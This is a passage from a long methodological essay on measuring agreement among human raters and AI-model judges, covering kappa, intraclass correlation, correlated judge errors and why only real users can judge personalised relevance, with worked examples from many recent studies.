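|---|---|---|
| Rater A: suits | 88 | 5 |
| Rater A: doesn't suit | 5 | 2 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 answers. But each of them says yes 93% of the time, and two people who said yes that often without reading anything would agree on about 87% (0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. The problem lies with the unsuitable answers. At least one rater rejected 12 answers, but they both rejected only two. If they had both accepted 45 answers and both rejected 45, raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80.

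Some researchers report only the raw percentage of agreement. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate agents, cites as an example a study in which 40 contractors ranked answers and agreed 72% to 77% of the time. When raters choose between two answers and pick each equally often, 75% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.5.

Ordinary kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 and a 5, so researchers often use a correlation for scores on a scale. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and a rank correlation measures how similarly two raters order the answers. Neither detects a constant difference in strictness. If one rater gives four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, both correlations are a perfect 1, although the raters never give the same score. Kappa for these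 scores is −0.23, which means the raters agree less often than expected by chance.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. The rest comes from the raters. One version measures consistency and ignores constant differences between raters, so it is 1 for these two raters. Another measures absolute agreement and is 0.77 for them.

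Consistency and absolute agreement can differ widely in practice. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), four model judges scored several models' replies in mental health conversations. For empathy and helpfulness, their consistency was between 0.73 and 0.91, but their absolute agreement was between 0.29 and 0.74. They mostly agreed on which model was better, but not on how good it was. For relevance, both consistency and absolute agreement were poor. Consistency is enough to rank four systems, as the 20-task study did, but comparing average scores from different panels requires absolute agreement too.

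### One rater and a panel

The average of a panel's ratings can be reliable even if individual raters' scores are not. In *Puda*, Maeda, Asai and colleagues (2026) describe a browser-based system that lets people choose how much of their browsing data to share with AI agents. They tested it with a travel planner and 20 fictional people. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the plans from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the person's preferences, whether they offered something new (serendipity), and whether the reasons given were valid (groundedness). In a preliminary check, eight people rated plans on the same three criteria.

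| | Preference match | Serendipity | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one person, ICC(2,1) | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Reliability of the average of eight, ICC(2,k) | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Correlation of the judge with that average | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The first two rows describe the same ratings. To see how one follows from the other, split every score into a part that all the raters share and a part that is peculiar to one rater. Let the total variance be 1 and the shared part's variance be r, which leaves 1 − r for the individual part. Averaging k raters leaves the shared part as it was. If the individual parts are unrelated, it divides their variance by k. The reliability of the average is the shared part's fraction of what remains:

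R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. With r = 0.47 and k = 8, it gives 3.76 / 4.29, or 0.88. It also reproduces the other two averages.

If each of the 15 experts in the study by Zhang, Li and colleagues were as reliable as one of Puda's raters, the panel's averages would have reliabilities of 0.93, 0.88 and 0.92. Even if each expert's reliability were only 0.2, the average of all 15 would have a reliability of 0.79. The experts could therefore disagree considerably and still produce a stable average for each answer.

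The formula must use the number of raters who scored each answer. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. On four of the five measures, the reported reliability was 0.20 to 0.26 for a single rater and 0.79 to 0.84 for the raters' average. The formula gives those higher values for 15 raters, but only eight to ten experts rated each transcript. With nine raters, it gives about 0.69 to 0.76. The paper warns against reading the higher values as direct estimates of reliability.

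On the fifth measure, single-rater reliability was 0.03. This measure depended on how the counsellor handled a client's resistance, and the simulated clients rarely resisted. An ICC can be low because raters disagree or because the answers they rate hardly differ.

A stable average can still be wrong, because the Spearman-Brown formula counts everything the raters share as signal, including their shared mistakes. Fifteen experts who know the museum lover's profile, but not that she has already seen the National Museum twice, might all give a plan built around that museum a 5, and another 15 would probably do the same. Adding raters brings the average closer to the score people would give based on her profile, which may differ from the score she would give.

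Puda's model judge had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the human average, and noise in that average can't be the main reason. A judge that perfectly tracked the raters' shared opinion would have reached about 0.94 on preference match (the square root of 0.88). A ninth person as reliable as the other eight would have been expected to reach roughly 0.64, 0.51 and 0.62 on the three criteria, and the judge scored below that on all three.

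Maeda and colleagues suggest that the judge applied the criteria strictly while people relied on unstated context. They still consider the judge robust enough to compare the kinds of data a user might share. That is reasonable for large differences, such as the rise in its average score from 2.28 with no user data to 4.32 with a detailed browsing history. It is less convincing for the paper's main result, that a list of broad interests achieves 97.2% of the detailed history's score (4.20 against 4.32), because a small but consistent bias could create or hide a gap of 0.12. The judge was also given the detailed history, which might have raised its scores for plans that drew on that history.

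### How three benchmarks checked their judges

Benchmark developers often validate a model judge by comparing it with people on a small sample. Three benchmarks from 2026 did this in different ways. RealPref, introduced in *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), tests whether assistants follow preferences that came up in long conversations. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether personal agents improve from one session to the next. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests phone agents on vague requests, such as ordering lunch, where the agent has to work out the user's preferences from a log of past behaviour or by asking.

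| Benchmark | What the raters scored | Human raters | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealPref | Awareness of a preference, fit with it, and answer quality (1–5) | Two people, after practice with the judge's scoring guide | 100 answers | Overall correlation of 0.88 between judge and humans |
| PAST-Bench | Results of open-ended tasks (0–1) | Two of the paper's authors | 48 results | Judge within 0.25 of the human average on 68.8% |
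| KnowU-Bench | Attempts at phone tasks (0–1) | Four experts | 26 attempts | Rules plus a model judge came closer to the human average than rules alone |

RealPref's correlation is much higher than Puda's, but its raters had an easier task. The scoring guide defines each score. For example, an answer gets a 1 for fit if it suggests only things the user doesn't accept, which is close to a factual question once the rater knows the preference. The scores also clustered towards the two ends of the scale, where answers are easier to tell apart. An answer gets a 5 for awareness only if it is "consistently centered on the preference". People and models may agree that an answer meets this standard even if the user would find the answer tiresome.

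The two human judges had a kappa of 0.77, based on only 20 answers. Guo and colleagues also compared their judge, Claude Sonnet 4, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 2,000 answers and found a correlation of 0.86, but two models can agree because they make the same mistakes.

In the PAST-Bench check, the raters didn't know which model had produced a result or what score the judge had given it. The paper also reports that the judge came within 0.5 of the human average on 91.7% of the samples. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a judge that gave every result 0.5 would always come that close. The actual judge differed from the human average by more than 0.5 on four of the 48 samples, and by more than 0.25 on 15. The two authors differed from each other by more than 0.25 only once.

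Authors are convenient raters because they know how they meant the scoring guide to work, but for the same reason they may agree with each other more closely than outsiders would. Xue and colleagues describe the judge's agreement as "useful but imperfect" and don't regard the judge as a substitute for people.

In KnowU-Bench, adding a model judge to fixed rules brought scores closer to the experts' scores. This result is harder to compare with the others because it doesn't show how well the judge would have done alone. None of the three checks involved real users, so the human raters, like the model judges, were scoring on behalf of somebody else.

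### Agreement with whom?

How often a model judge agrees with people depends heavily on which people it is compared with. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. For each of 25 requests per field, the experts chose between an answer from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 and ten lay people per field judged the same pairs.

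| Raw agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Judge with experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| Judge with lay people | 80% | 80% |

If each model won half the comparisons, chance agreement would be 50%, so 64% agreement would give a kappa of 0.28 and 75% would give 0.50. If both the judge and the experts usually preferred GPT-4o, the stronger model, chance agreement would be higher and both kappas would be lower.

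The judge agreed with the dietitians about which answer was more personalised only 56% of the time, and 44% when it was told to act as an expert. Each of these two figures seems to be based on about ten questions, so a different result on one question could explain the drop. In mental health, agreement was 67% with or without the instruction to act as an expert.

The reasons raters gave show that the experts caught inaccurate and potentially harmful advice that the judge missed. The experts also preferred short, simple explanations, while the judge tended to rate detailed ones as clearer. Lay people presumably missed some of the same errors as the judge, which would help explain why they agreed with it so often. The 20-task study's developers note that its human and model results broadly agree, but if its experts had no special knowledge of, say, diets or fitness, their agreement with the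 judges is weaker evidence that the advice was sound.

The models in the 2024 study are now old, and later work in mental health has found closer agreement. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts and two model judges rated how far emotional support responses soothed, reframed or endorsed what the user had said. The judges' kappas with the average of the two experts ranged from 0.63 to 0.72. The experts' kappas with each other were 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. On endorsing, each judge agreed more closely with the experts' average than the experts did with each other. The paper warns that this doesn't make the judges better than the experts. An average is easier to agree with than one person's scores because it contains less individual noise, as in Puda.

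### Why four judges are not four independent witnesses

Four independent witnesses are more convincing than one because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose instead that n judges' errors each have variance σ² and that any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

For independent judges it would be σ²/n. The panel is therefore worth

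n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. If four judges' errors correlate at 0.6, they count as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.6), or about 1.4. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

The formula resembles Spearman-Brown because both describe the variance of an average. In Spearman-Brown, a panel looks more reliable when the raters' scores are highly correlated, but this formula uses the correlation between their errors, and a high one makes the panel less informative. Telling the two correlations apart requires correct answers to compare the scores with.

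In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three models from different developers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, choose the better of two answers on test sets where the correct choice was known. The models' errors correlated at 0.56 on one test and 0.60 on another, which makes the three judges equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. On the first test they were 91% to 93% accurate, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

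Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar pattern with nine somewhat older models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Using models from different developers barely helped, as the most correlated pair (0.60) was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on these tasks.

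A panel can also do worse than its best member. *Measurement Without Validity* describes a study in which a single GPT-4o-mini judge had a kappa of 0.57 with human graders, while a panel of three models had 0.43. Two humans had a kappa of 0.84 with each other.

Very different judges share fewer errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. Yet the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. Adding more independent judges helps only if they are also reasonably accurate.

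In the PARPO study, the experts and all four model judges ranked the same system first. The judges came from four developers, but if their errors had a correlation of 0.6, they would count as only about 1.4 independent judges. With a correlation of 0.3, they would count as about 2.1. Both correlations are assumptions here, and the 0.6 comes from tests of general answer quality and safety. Nobody can calculate the actual correlation for user relevance in this study, because its users are fictional and can't supply the correct scores.

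A low effective number doesn't mean that the verdict is wrong, as the 93.3% accuracy of three highly correlated judges shows.

In the study by Zhang, Liu and August, models agreed with one another much better than with people, so the 15 experts probably add more than a fifth model would. But the experts and the model judges presumably worked from the same descriptions of the users, so they would all miss whatever those descriptions left out.

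Counting every vote separately exaggerates the evidence in another way. Hossain and colleagues tested whether one set of answers was significantly better than another, first counting each judge's vote as an observation and then counting each pair of answers as a single observation. In up to 28% of their comparisons, the difference was significant only when votes were counted separately. A significance test on the 3,600 scores that the experts may have given would also need to avoid treating every score as independent.

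### Disagreement as error and as taste

When a question has a right answer, disagreement means that at least one rater is wrong. *Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) tested whether models can predict how 14 autobiographers behaved in passages the models hadn't seen. The study used no human raters, but it checked its model judges on made-up responses with known scores. One response was the correct passage followed by generic padding, which should have received a 5. Three Claude models gave it 5.00 on average, GPT-4o gave it 3.35 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 1.20. Because the correct score was known, no human ratings were needed to see that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had misapplied the scale. Raters who disagree about whether a restaurant serves vegan food can likewise look it up.

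Experts can also disagree for good reasons. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses to mental health prompts, and their pooled single-rater ICC was just 0.27. On four of the measures, they agreed less than chance would predict. They disagreed most about the highest-stakes responses. The paper traces this to different clinical frameworks, so a response that one expert considered good practice could look like a mistake to another. More training on the rating scale would not necessarily make them agree, and their average score may represent a view that none of them holds.

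When answers are personalised, a rater's sincere and stable taste can still be an error. Suppose one expert hates early starts and marks down a Tokyo plan that begins at a fish market at six in the morning. The developers learn about the target user from that score only if she hates early starts too. Averaging the scores of 15 experts reduces the problem if their tastes vary, but not if most of them dislike early starts. When two target users differ in this way, the difference isn't an error, because a personalised agent should respond to it.

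Evaluators can partly separate these cases by asking raters to score some answers again a few weeks later. Raters who contradict their own earlier scores were probably careless or unsure what the scale meant. If raters repeat their earlier scores but still disagree with one another, their reasons can show whether they disagree about the facts, the scale or what the user would want.

It also helps to publish the spread of scores, because the average can hide disagreement. The fish market plan would average 3.1 if eight experts gave it a 5 and seven gave it a 1, and 3 if all 15 found it mediocre and gave it a 3. In the first case, the plan may be ideal for some users and hopeless for others, and the developers need to find out which kind of user they have.

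## Can anyone but the user judge personal relevance?

Outside raters, human or model, can't know what a user profile leaves out. Suppose 100 people all have the museum lover's profile. Seventy would enjoy a day built around the National Museum, and the other 30 have been there too often. The profile doesn't record past visits, so raters who rely on it can't tell the two groups apart. The best a rater can do is approve the plan for all 100 and be wrong about 30.

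More generally, let q be the share of people with a given profile who prefer the first of two answers. The highest accuracy that any rater can reach from profiles alone is

E[max(q, 1 − q)],

where E is the average over profiles. A better rater can come closer to this limit, but only more information about the users can raise it.

When the users are invented, as they were for the 15 experts, no one can correct a rater's wrong guess. Researchers need real users to test whether outsiders' scores match the users' own judgements.

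### Predicting real people's choices

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, ran an early test of this kind. They gave model judges a description of a real person, a question and two possible responses, and asked which response the person would prefer. The descriptions included demographics, personality and what people had written about themselves. Each judge also rated its certainty from 1 to 100, and the researchers set the threshold for high certainty at 80. The table shows the results for GPT-4, the best of the four models overall. Random guessing would be right half the time.

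| Source of the choices | Accuracy overall | Share of cases with high certainty | Accuracy when certain | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit (posts that reveal facts about their author) | 94.6% | 46% | 94% | 95% |
| PRISM (chatbot users' preferred answers) | 72.8% | 12% | 91% | 70% |
| OpinionQA (answers to US opinion surveys) | 63.5% | 16% | 80% | 60% |
| Empathetic Conversations (reactions to upsetting news) | 59.1% | 1% | (only 4 cases) | 59% |

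GPT-4 averages 72.5% over the four sources, but Personal Reddit inflates that figure. In that test, one response plainly matches the description and the other doesn't. For example, the judge might have to decide whether someone who enjoys the outdoors wrote "I love hiking" or a line about watching films indoors. The researchers point out that this is closer to reading comprehension than to personalisation. Without Personal Reddit, GPT-4's average drops to 65%.

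"Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?" attributes much of the error to "persona sparsity", which is the same problem of missing information. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, doesn't help much in predicting which drinks they like. The judge is asked how certain it is so that it can recognise such cases. This worked fairly well for GPT-4, which became less certain when it had less information. With only a person's education, location and ethnicity, it was highly certain about 239 survey answers, compared with 480 when it had more information. With just one of those three facts, it was certain about fewer than 1%. GPT-3.5 was no more accurate on the survey questions when it was certain.

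However, an evaluator who kept only the high-certainty verdicts on PRISM and OpinionQA would discard more than four-fifths of the cases. The remaining cases are probably those where the preference is easiest to guess, such as a vegan choosing between a steakhouse and a falafel bar. An agent could do well on these and still fail wherever the profile doesn't make the preference clear.

People predicted the answers about as accurately as the model. For 300 of the survey cases, three paid strangers read the description and predicted the person's answer, and their majority vote was right 63.3% of the time. GPT-4 was right on 62.3% of the same cases. When certain, GPT-4 was right 79% of the time and the strangers 71%, but there were only 48 and 42 such cases, too few to show a real difference. The similar overall scores suggest that the descriptions limited the accuracy of both, though possibly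 neither made the best use of them.

In the test by Liu and colleagues, people checked answers against a record. Outsiders can do this much more reliably than they can predict what someone will choose.

Human raters also tend to disagree when they guess what someone else would like. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), paid annotators read pairs of conversations and chose the system they thought the user would find more satisfying. Two annotators agreed on only 47% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.19. Each agreed somewhat more often with the model judges (59%), partly because the annotators often called a tie and the judges rarely did.

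Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, asked graduate students to compare coding answers on behalf of a beginner or an advanced developer. The students agreed on the better answer 94% of the time when the request was a standard benchmark problem, but only 40% when it had been rewritten to suit the user. Only eight comparisons used rewritten requests, and the answers to these were longer and harder to read, so the researchers call this result inconclusive. They also note that the students were judging for someone whose preferences they might not share.

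A model judge and human raters can also agree closely, as the judge and nine students who read the same profiles did in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*. But nobody asked the people the profiles describe, so this agreement can't show whether the students and the judge were right about them.

Researchers who test search engines faced this choice of rater long before chatbots. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (2022) calls raters "gold" if they came up with the search themselves and "bronze" if they didn't and also don't know the subject well. It cites Chouldechova and Mease's finding that ratings are more valuable when they come from the person who made the search.

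### How far does a fuller profile help?

If thin profiles are the problem, longer ones should help, and research on digital twins offers a way to check. To create a digital twin, researchers give a language model a real person's answers to many questions, then ask it to predict that person's answers to new ones. For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), 2,058 Americans spent an average of 2.4 hours answering questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic choices, producing a more systematic record of each person than most assistants will ever have of a user.

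*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that twins built from these data predict individual answers with about 72% accuracy, which is 88% of the accuracy people achieve when they answer the same questions twice. This implies that people repeated their own answers about 82% of the time (0.72 / 0.88), so even a perfect judge of such answers would seem to be wrong in nearly a fifth of cases.

That makes the twins look nearly as good as possible, but a twin can get many answers right just by giving the answer most people give. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) therefore measures, for each question, how well the twins predict who will answer higher and who lower. Twins with detailed information did better than those with thinner descriptions, whose correlation with the real answers was 0.145. The detailed twins' correlation was still only about as strong as the one between people's height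 and their intelligence. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly found that on personality tests, models often stayed close to the population average, so a low average error didn't show that they had captured the individual.

A model judge's scores can also correlate well with real users' ratings without measuring personal relevance. Suppose a judge gives a well-organised Tokyo plan a 5 and a chaotic one a 2, whoever the user is. Most users would agree, so the judge's scores would correlate well with each user's ratings, even though they ignore the difference between what the museum lover and the anime fan want. A fairer test collects many users' ratings of one plan and checks whether the judge can predict who will like it.

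### What users found that the judges had missed

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, scored MyScholarQA first with model judges and then with its users. MyScholarQA is a research assistant that searches scientific papers and writes a report. Users pick papers that reflect their interests, and a language model infers from these a profile of what the user knows, believes and prefers. When the user asks a question, the system proposes both personalised and generic actions that would shape the report, such as adding a section on metrics. Users can edit the profile and choose among the actions before the system writes the report.

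The first round of tests followed common practice and involved no users. The researchers took questions from an existing benchmark and paired each with sets of papers by real computer scientists, who had not asked the question. Four language models then proposed actions. Given the profile, a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the personalised actions over the generic ones 91% to 95% of the time, depending on which model had written them. To validate this judge, one of the researchers also chose between personalised and generic actions, without seeing the judge's choices, and agreed with it 93.3% of the time.

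Five students who had tried an early version of the system liked about 60% of both the personalised and the generic actions. This doesn't strictly contradict the judge's result, because the judge had to pick the actions that suited a profile better, and a user can see that an action suits her profile without wanting it. Five people are also a small sample. When the students compared whole reports on their own questions, all five preferred the personalised ones.

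For the main study, the researchers interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each. The participants brought five papers and three questions of their own, and thought aloud while they reviewed their profiles, chose actions and rated the reports. They were satisfied in 73% of their 1,044 judgments. One researcher sorted the complaints into 20 types, and a second agreed with 90% of the labels in a sample of 60. The table lists the nine most common types, each with its share of the complaints about that kind of output.

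| Output | What was wrong | Share of complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Terms or details that don't fit the user's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | A claim about all the user's work that holds for only part of it | 17.9% |
| Profile | A habit that everyone in the field shares | 12.8% |
| Profile | A false contrast ("You are X, not Y") | 12.2% |
| Action | Too narrow, so the report would leave out too much | 43.8% |
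| Action | Too far from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Too vague to be informative | 38.0% |
| Report | The wrong style or format for this user | 25.3% |
| Report | Part of the requested action ignored | 22.8% |

An outsider could have caught some of these problems. Anyone can compare a report with the action it was supposed to follow, and a specialist would notice misused terms. But whether a report is too narrow depends on what the user wants to do with it. A rarer complaint was that a statement in the profile was true but concerned a part of the user's work they didn't care about, which an outsider couldn't tell however many of the user's papers they read.

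The paper's description of all nine problems as invisible to its offline measures is a little strong, because one measure checked whether actions conflicted with the question. It found conflicts in 16% to 28% of the personalised actions and 6% to 11% of the generic ones, an early sign that personalisation was pulling the system away from what users had asked. The offline tests did not show how much this would bother people.

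The researchers tested whether a better prompt would let model judges predict the complaints. They gave four judges the same material the users had seen, a definition of the problem to look for, and six examples. For each output that a user had disliked, the test included two that the same user had liked, one of them chosen to be as similar in style as possible to the disliked one. A judge that always answered "liked" would therefore be right two-thirds of the time. None of the judges did significantly better than this on any of the problems, and giving them fewer examples or removing the definitions didn't help.

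This is a demanding standard, and judges that fail it may still have learned something. A judge that objected to 60% of the disliked outputs and 30% of the liked ones would be twice as likely to object when the user did, but its accuracy would still be exactly two-thirds. The samples were also small. With 60 examples, a judge would have to be right on at least 47 (78%) to beat the simple guess by a statistically significant margin, and on more than that under the stricter threshold the researchers used because they ran many tests. The result shows that these judges can't replace the users, but they might help decide which outputs a person should check.

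Balepur and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one system, with computer scientists, and that other prompts or judges trained on more user data might do better. They found offline tests useful for checking things such as citation accuracy, and they recommend combining these tests with user studies.

Few researchers ask users to judge personal relevance themselves. One research team searched the 2025 proceedings of the ACL, a leading conference on language technology, for titles that mentioned personalisation, and found 31 papers with a new method or test. Only two ran a study with real users who supplied their own requests or data and rated the results. One had eight participants, and the other collected satisfaction ratings from 1,233 users of a tool that recommends papers. By the count in the team's appendix, 18 of the 31 papers used model judges, and ten of these checked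 whether the judge was reliable.

### Judges that learn from one person's verdicts

Past decisions are more direct evidence of how a person chooses than a profile is. In *PersonaJudge*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) therefore gave a model judge examples of one person's verdicts on earlier answers and asked it to predict that person's next verdict.

The researchers recruited 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of chatbot replies and chose A, B or neutral. Some rated which reply was more helpful, some rated which was less harmful, and ten did both, for 4,200 judgments in all. The researchers logged how the annotators navigated the screen, then played the recording back to them and asked them to explain their decisions aloud. For each annotator on each task, 40 judgments formed a pool of examples and the other 60 were used for testing. The model judge received between one and eight examples,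 with or without the explanations and the logs.

| Judge | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among three options | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| No personal examples, average of four models | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Personal examples, average of all settings | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no personal examples | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight examples with explanations | 58.1% | 55.8% |

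In the best recommended setting, personal examples improved accuracy by 9.9 and 5.8 percentage points. The researchers picked this setting from 64 after seeing the test results, so the true gain is probably a little smaller. Another annotator's examples helped less, so part of the benefit was clearly personal. Explanations helped most but took about five times as long to collect as the logs. Adding the logs made predictions worse.

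Even the best setting was wrong more than 40% of the time. Overall, the method did not significantly beat a rule that always guesses the person's most common label. That rule is useless for comparing two agents because it gives the same verdict whatever they write, so the result shows how little of each person's judgment the method had captured. On the roughly one in five items where someone disagreed with the majority, the method matched that person's label about 36% of the time. A judge that follows the majority would score zero on these items, as He and colleagues stress, but a random guess would score about 33%.

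Accuracy in predicting a person's helpfulness judgments, averaged over all settings, ranged from 39% to 66%, and it was lowest for people who often chose neutral or disagreed with the group. These users may most need a personal judge, since a judge built on average preferences already serves the others reasonably well. The annotators did not repeat any judgments later, so nobody knows how much of the error comes from their own inconsistency.

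This task also differs from a personalised agent's because the annotators were reading other people's conversations, so the judge was learning to imitate a third-party rater. A model trained on users' own verdicts beat an ordinary judge at predicting the choices of the 87 ChatGPT users described earlier, so those verdicts also contain information a judge can learn from.

Whether a personal judge is good enough depends on its purpose. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) proposes hiding a fifth of people's past ratings and using them to test a judge in two ways. The first test measures how close the judge's scores come to the hidden ratings, and the second checks whether the judge ranks recommendation systems in the same order as those ratings do. A judge could fail the first test and pass the second if its errors cancelled out across many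 users. Such a judge could help a developer choose between two agents, but not predict whether the museum lover will enjoy a particular plan.

### Does the best system depend on the user?

If everyone preferred the same systems, a panel's average would be a good guide for each user. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) tested this in *Personalized Benchmarking*, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. These voters are the target users because they judge answers to their own requests. The researchers ranked 20 models separately for each of the 115 people who had voted at least 25 times, and compared each personal ranking with the overall one.

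The correlation between personal and overall rankings depends heavily on how the ratings are calculated. It averaged 0.43 with Elo ratings, which start every model at the same level and adjust its rating after each vote. The average fell to 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry method, which finds the model strengths that best explain all the votes at once. At that level, a typical user would learn almost nothing about their own preferences from the overall ranking.

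Both figures come from the same votes, which is a reason to be careful. Someone who votes 25 times on 20 models sees each model two or three times on average. A personal ranking based on so few votes would differ from the overall ranking through luck alone, even if everyone had identical tastes. The Bradley-Terry method is especially sensitive to a model that happens to win or lose all its few comparisons. Gârbacea and colleagues instead interpret the gap as a sign that Elo hides real differences. They could test this by simulating 115 users who share the overall preferences, giving each the same number of votes as a real user, and measuring how far the resulting rankings diverge.

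The topics and writing style of a person's requests helped to predict that person's rankings, which is better evidence that people really differ. Using them cut the prediction error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry, compared with assuming that everybody has the average ranking. However, the test used only 18 people, and the researchers used the same people to choose the design of the prediction model, which tends to exaggerate the improvement.

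People can also rank models differently because they ask for different things. Itzhak and colleagues had model judges compare coding answers for an invented beginner. With standard benchmark questions, the judges preferred GPT-5.1 to the smaller GPT-OSS-20B only 3% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the questions as a beginner might ask them, with requests for simple code and explanations, this rose to 77%. Neutral rewording hardly changed the result. GPT-5.1 tends to give short answers unless asked for more, so the judges may have penalised it for not guessing something a real beginner would have said.

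PARPO's first place in the 20-task study is also based on an average, so SkillRL or GPT-4o might have been the better choice for some users. There is no way to check this because the users were invented.

### The answers that users receive

A judge can also go wrong by scoring an answer the user would never have seen. In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and send back the replies. They also sent the same prompts directly to the same models, with no account or history, as most benchmarks do.

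The answers varied much more in the users' accounts than over the direct connection. When the prompt asked for companies to recommend, Tesla appeared in 93% of the direct replies but 35% of those in the accounts, and Patagonia in 91% and 37%. Answers to exam questions varied too. On one medical question with a single correct answer, the users between them received all four possible answers. Some of the variation may come from differences between the chat apps and the direct connection, such as built-in instructions, rather than from what the apps knew about the users.

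Wang, Ho and Koyejo also tried to imitate real accounts by adding either a written profile or conversations from other people. Profiles generally produced the most varied recommendations, even more varied than those in the real accounts. A short profile may influence an answer more than the scattered history in a real account would, so tests like ETAPP, which give the agent a neat profile of an invented user, could overstate how much an agent adapts in practice. The study shows that offline tests can miss how a system behaves. It did not measure whether people liked what they received, so it cannot show whether the personalised answers were better.

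### What users get wrong

Users have the missing information, but their ratings are also imperfect. Usefulness is the hardest thing for them to judge, because they usually rate an answer before using it. A participant in the MyScholarQA interviews thought the system could be "a great timesaver", but reading one report isn't enough to know that. Balepur and colleagues suggest following users for longer and recording their behaviour, such as how long they take on a task and which citations they open.

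Ratings also reflect what people believe about the system. One participant skipped complicated actions until the assistant had shown that it understood the basics, and distrust of its abilities accounted for 13.5% of all complaints about actions. Users may therefore reject an action that they would have wanted from a system they trusted more. Some people instead trusted the system too much. The reports highlighted the passages that followed each chosen action, and when nothing was highlighted, these people assumed that no such material existed, when the system had failed to mark it.

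A user may be no better than a stranger at spotting the kind of false or harmful advice that experts caught in the study by Szymanski and colleagues. Someone who asks for a diet plan knows whether she would enjoy the meals, but may not know whether they contain enough iron.

People can also misjudge their own tastes. At breakfast, the museum lover might reject an afternoon of ceramics that would delight her, or approve a packed schedule that would exhaust her. Her morning rating reflects what she expects of the plan, so it can differ from an evening rating based on how the day went. A developer who collects only morning ratings will train an agent to make plans that sound good, whether or not they turn out well.

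## How much can blinding and twenty tasks establish?

The raters in the PARPO study were not the users, but they didn't know which system had written each answer. This removes one source of bias in PARPO's favour, since an expert who knows that an answer comes from the new system, and perhaps knows the people who built it, may read it more generously.

Labels affect model judges too. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then score the selections on a seven-point scale. No model wrote anything, so none could favour its own prose. The judges scored selections labelled "your own selection" 0.29 to 0.57 points higher than those credited to another language model, and whether the label was true made little difference. In *Quantifying Label-Induced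 Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), which used real model names, a false "own" label raised ratings of informativeness by 8 to 10 percentage points.

Researchers can hide more than names from evaluators. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), evaluators graded transcripts from two systems without knowing the hypothesis or that the transcripts came in matched pairs. The researchers also standardised the formatting and removed information about length. Zhang, Li and colleagues report only that they anonymised the answers.

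### What blinding leaves in place

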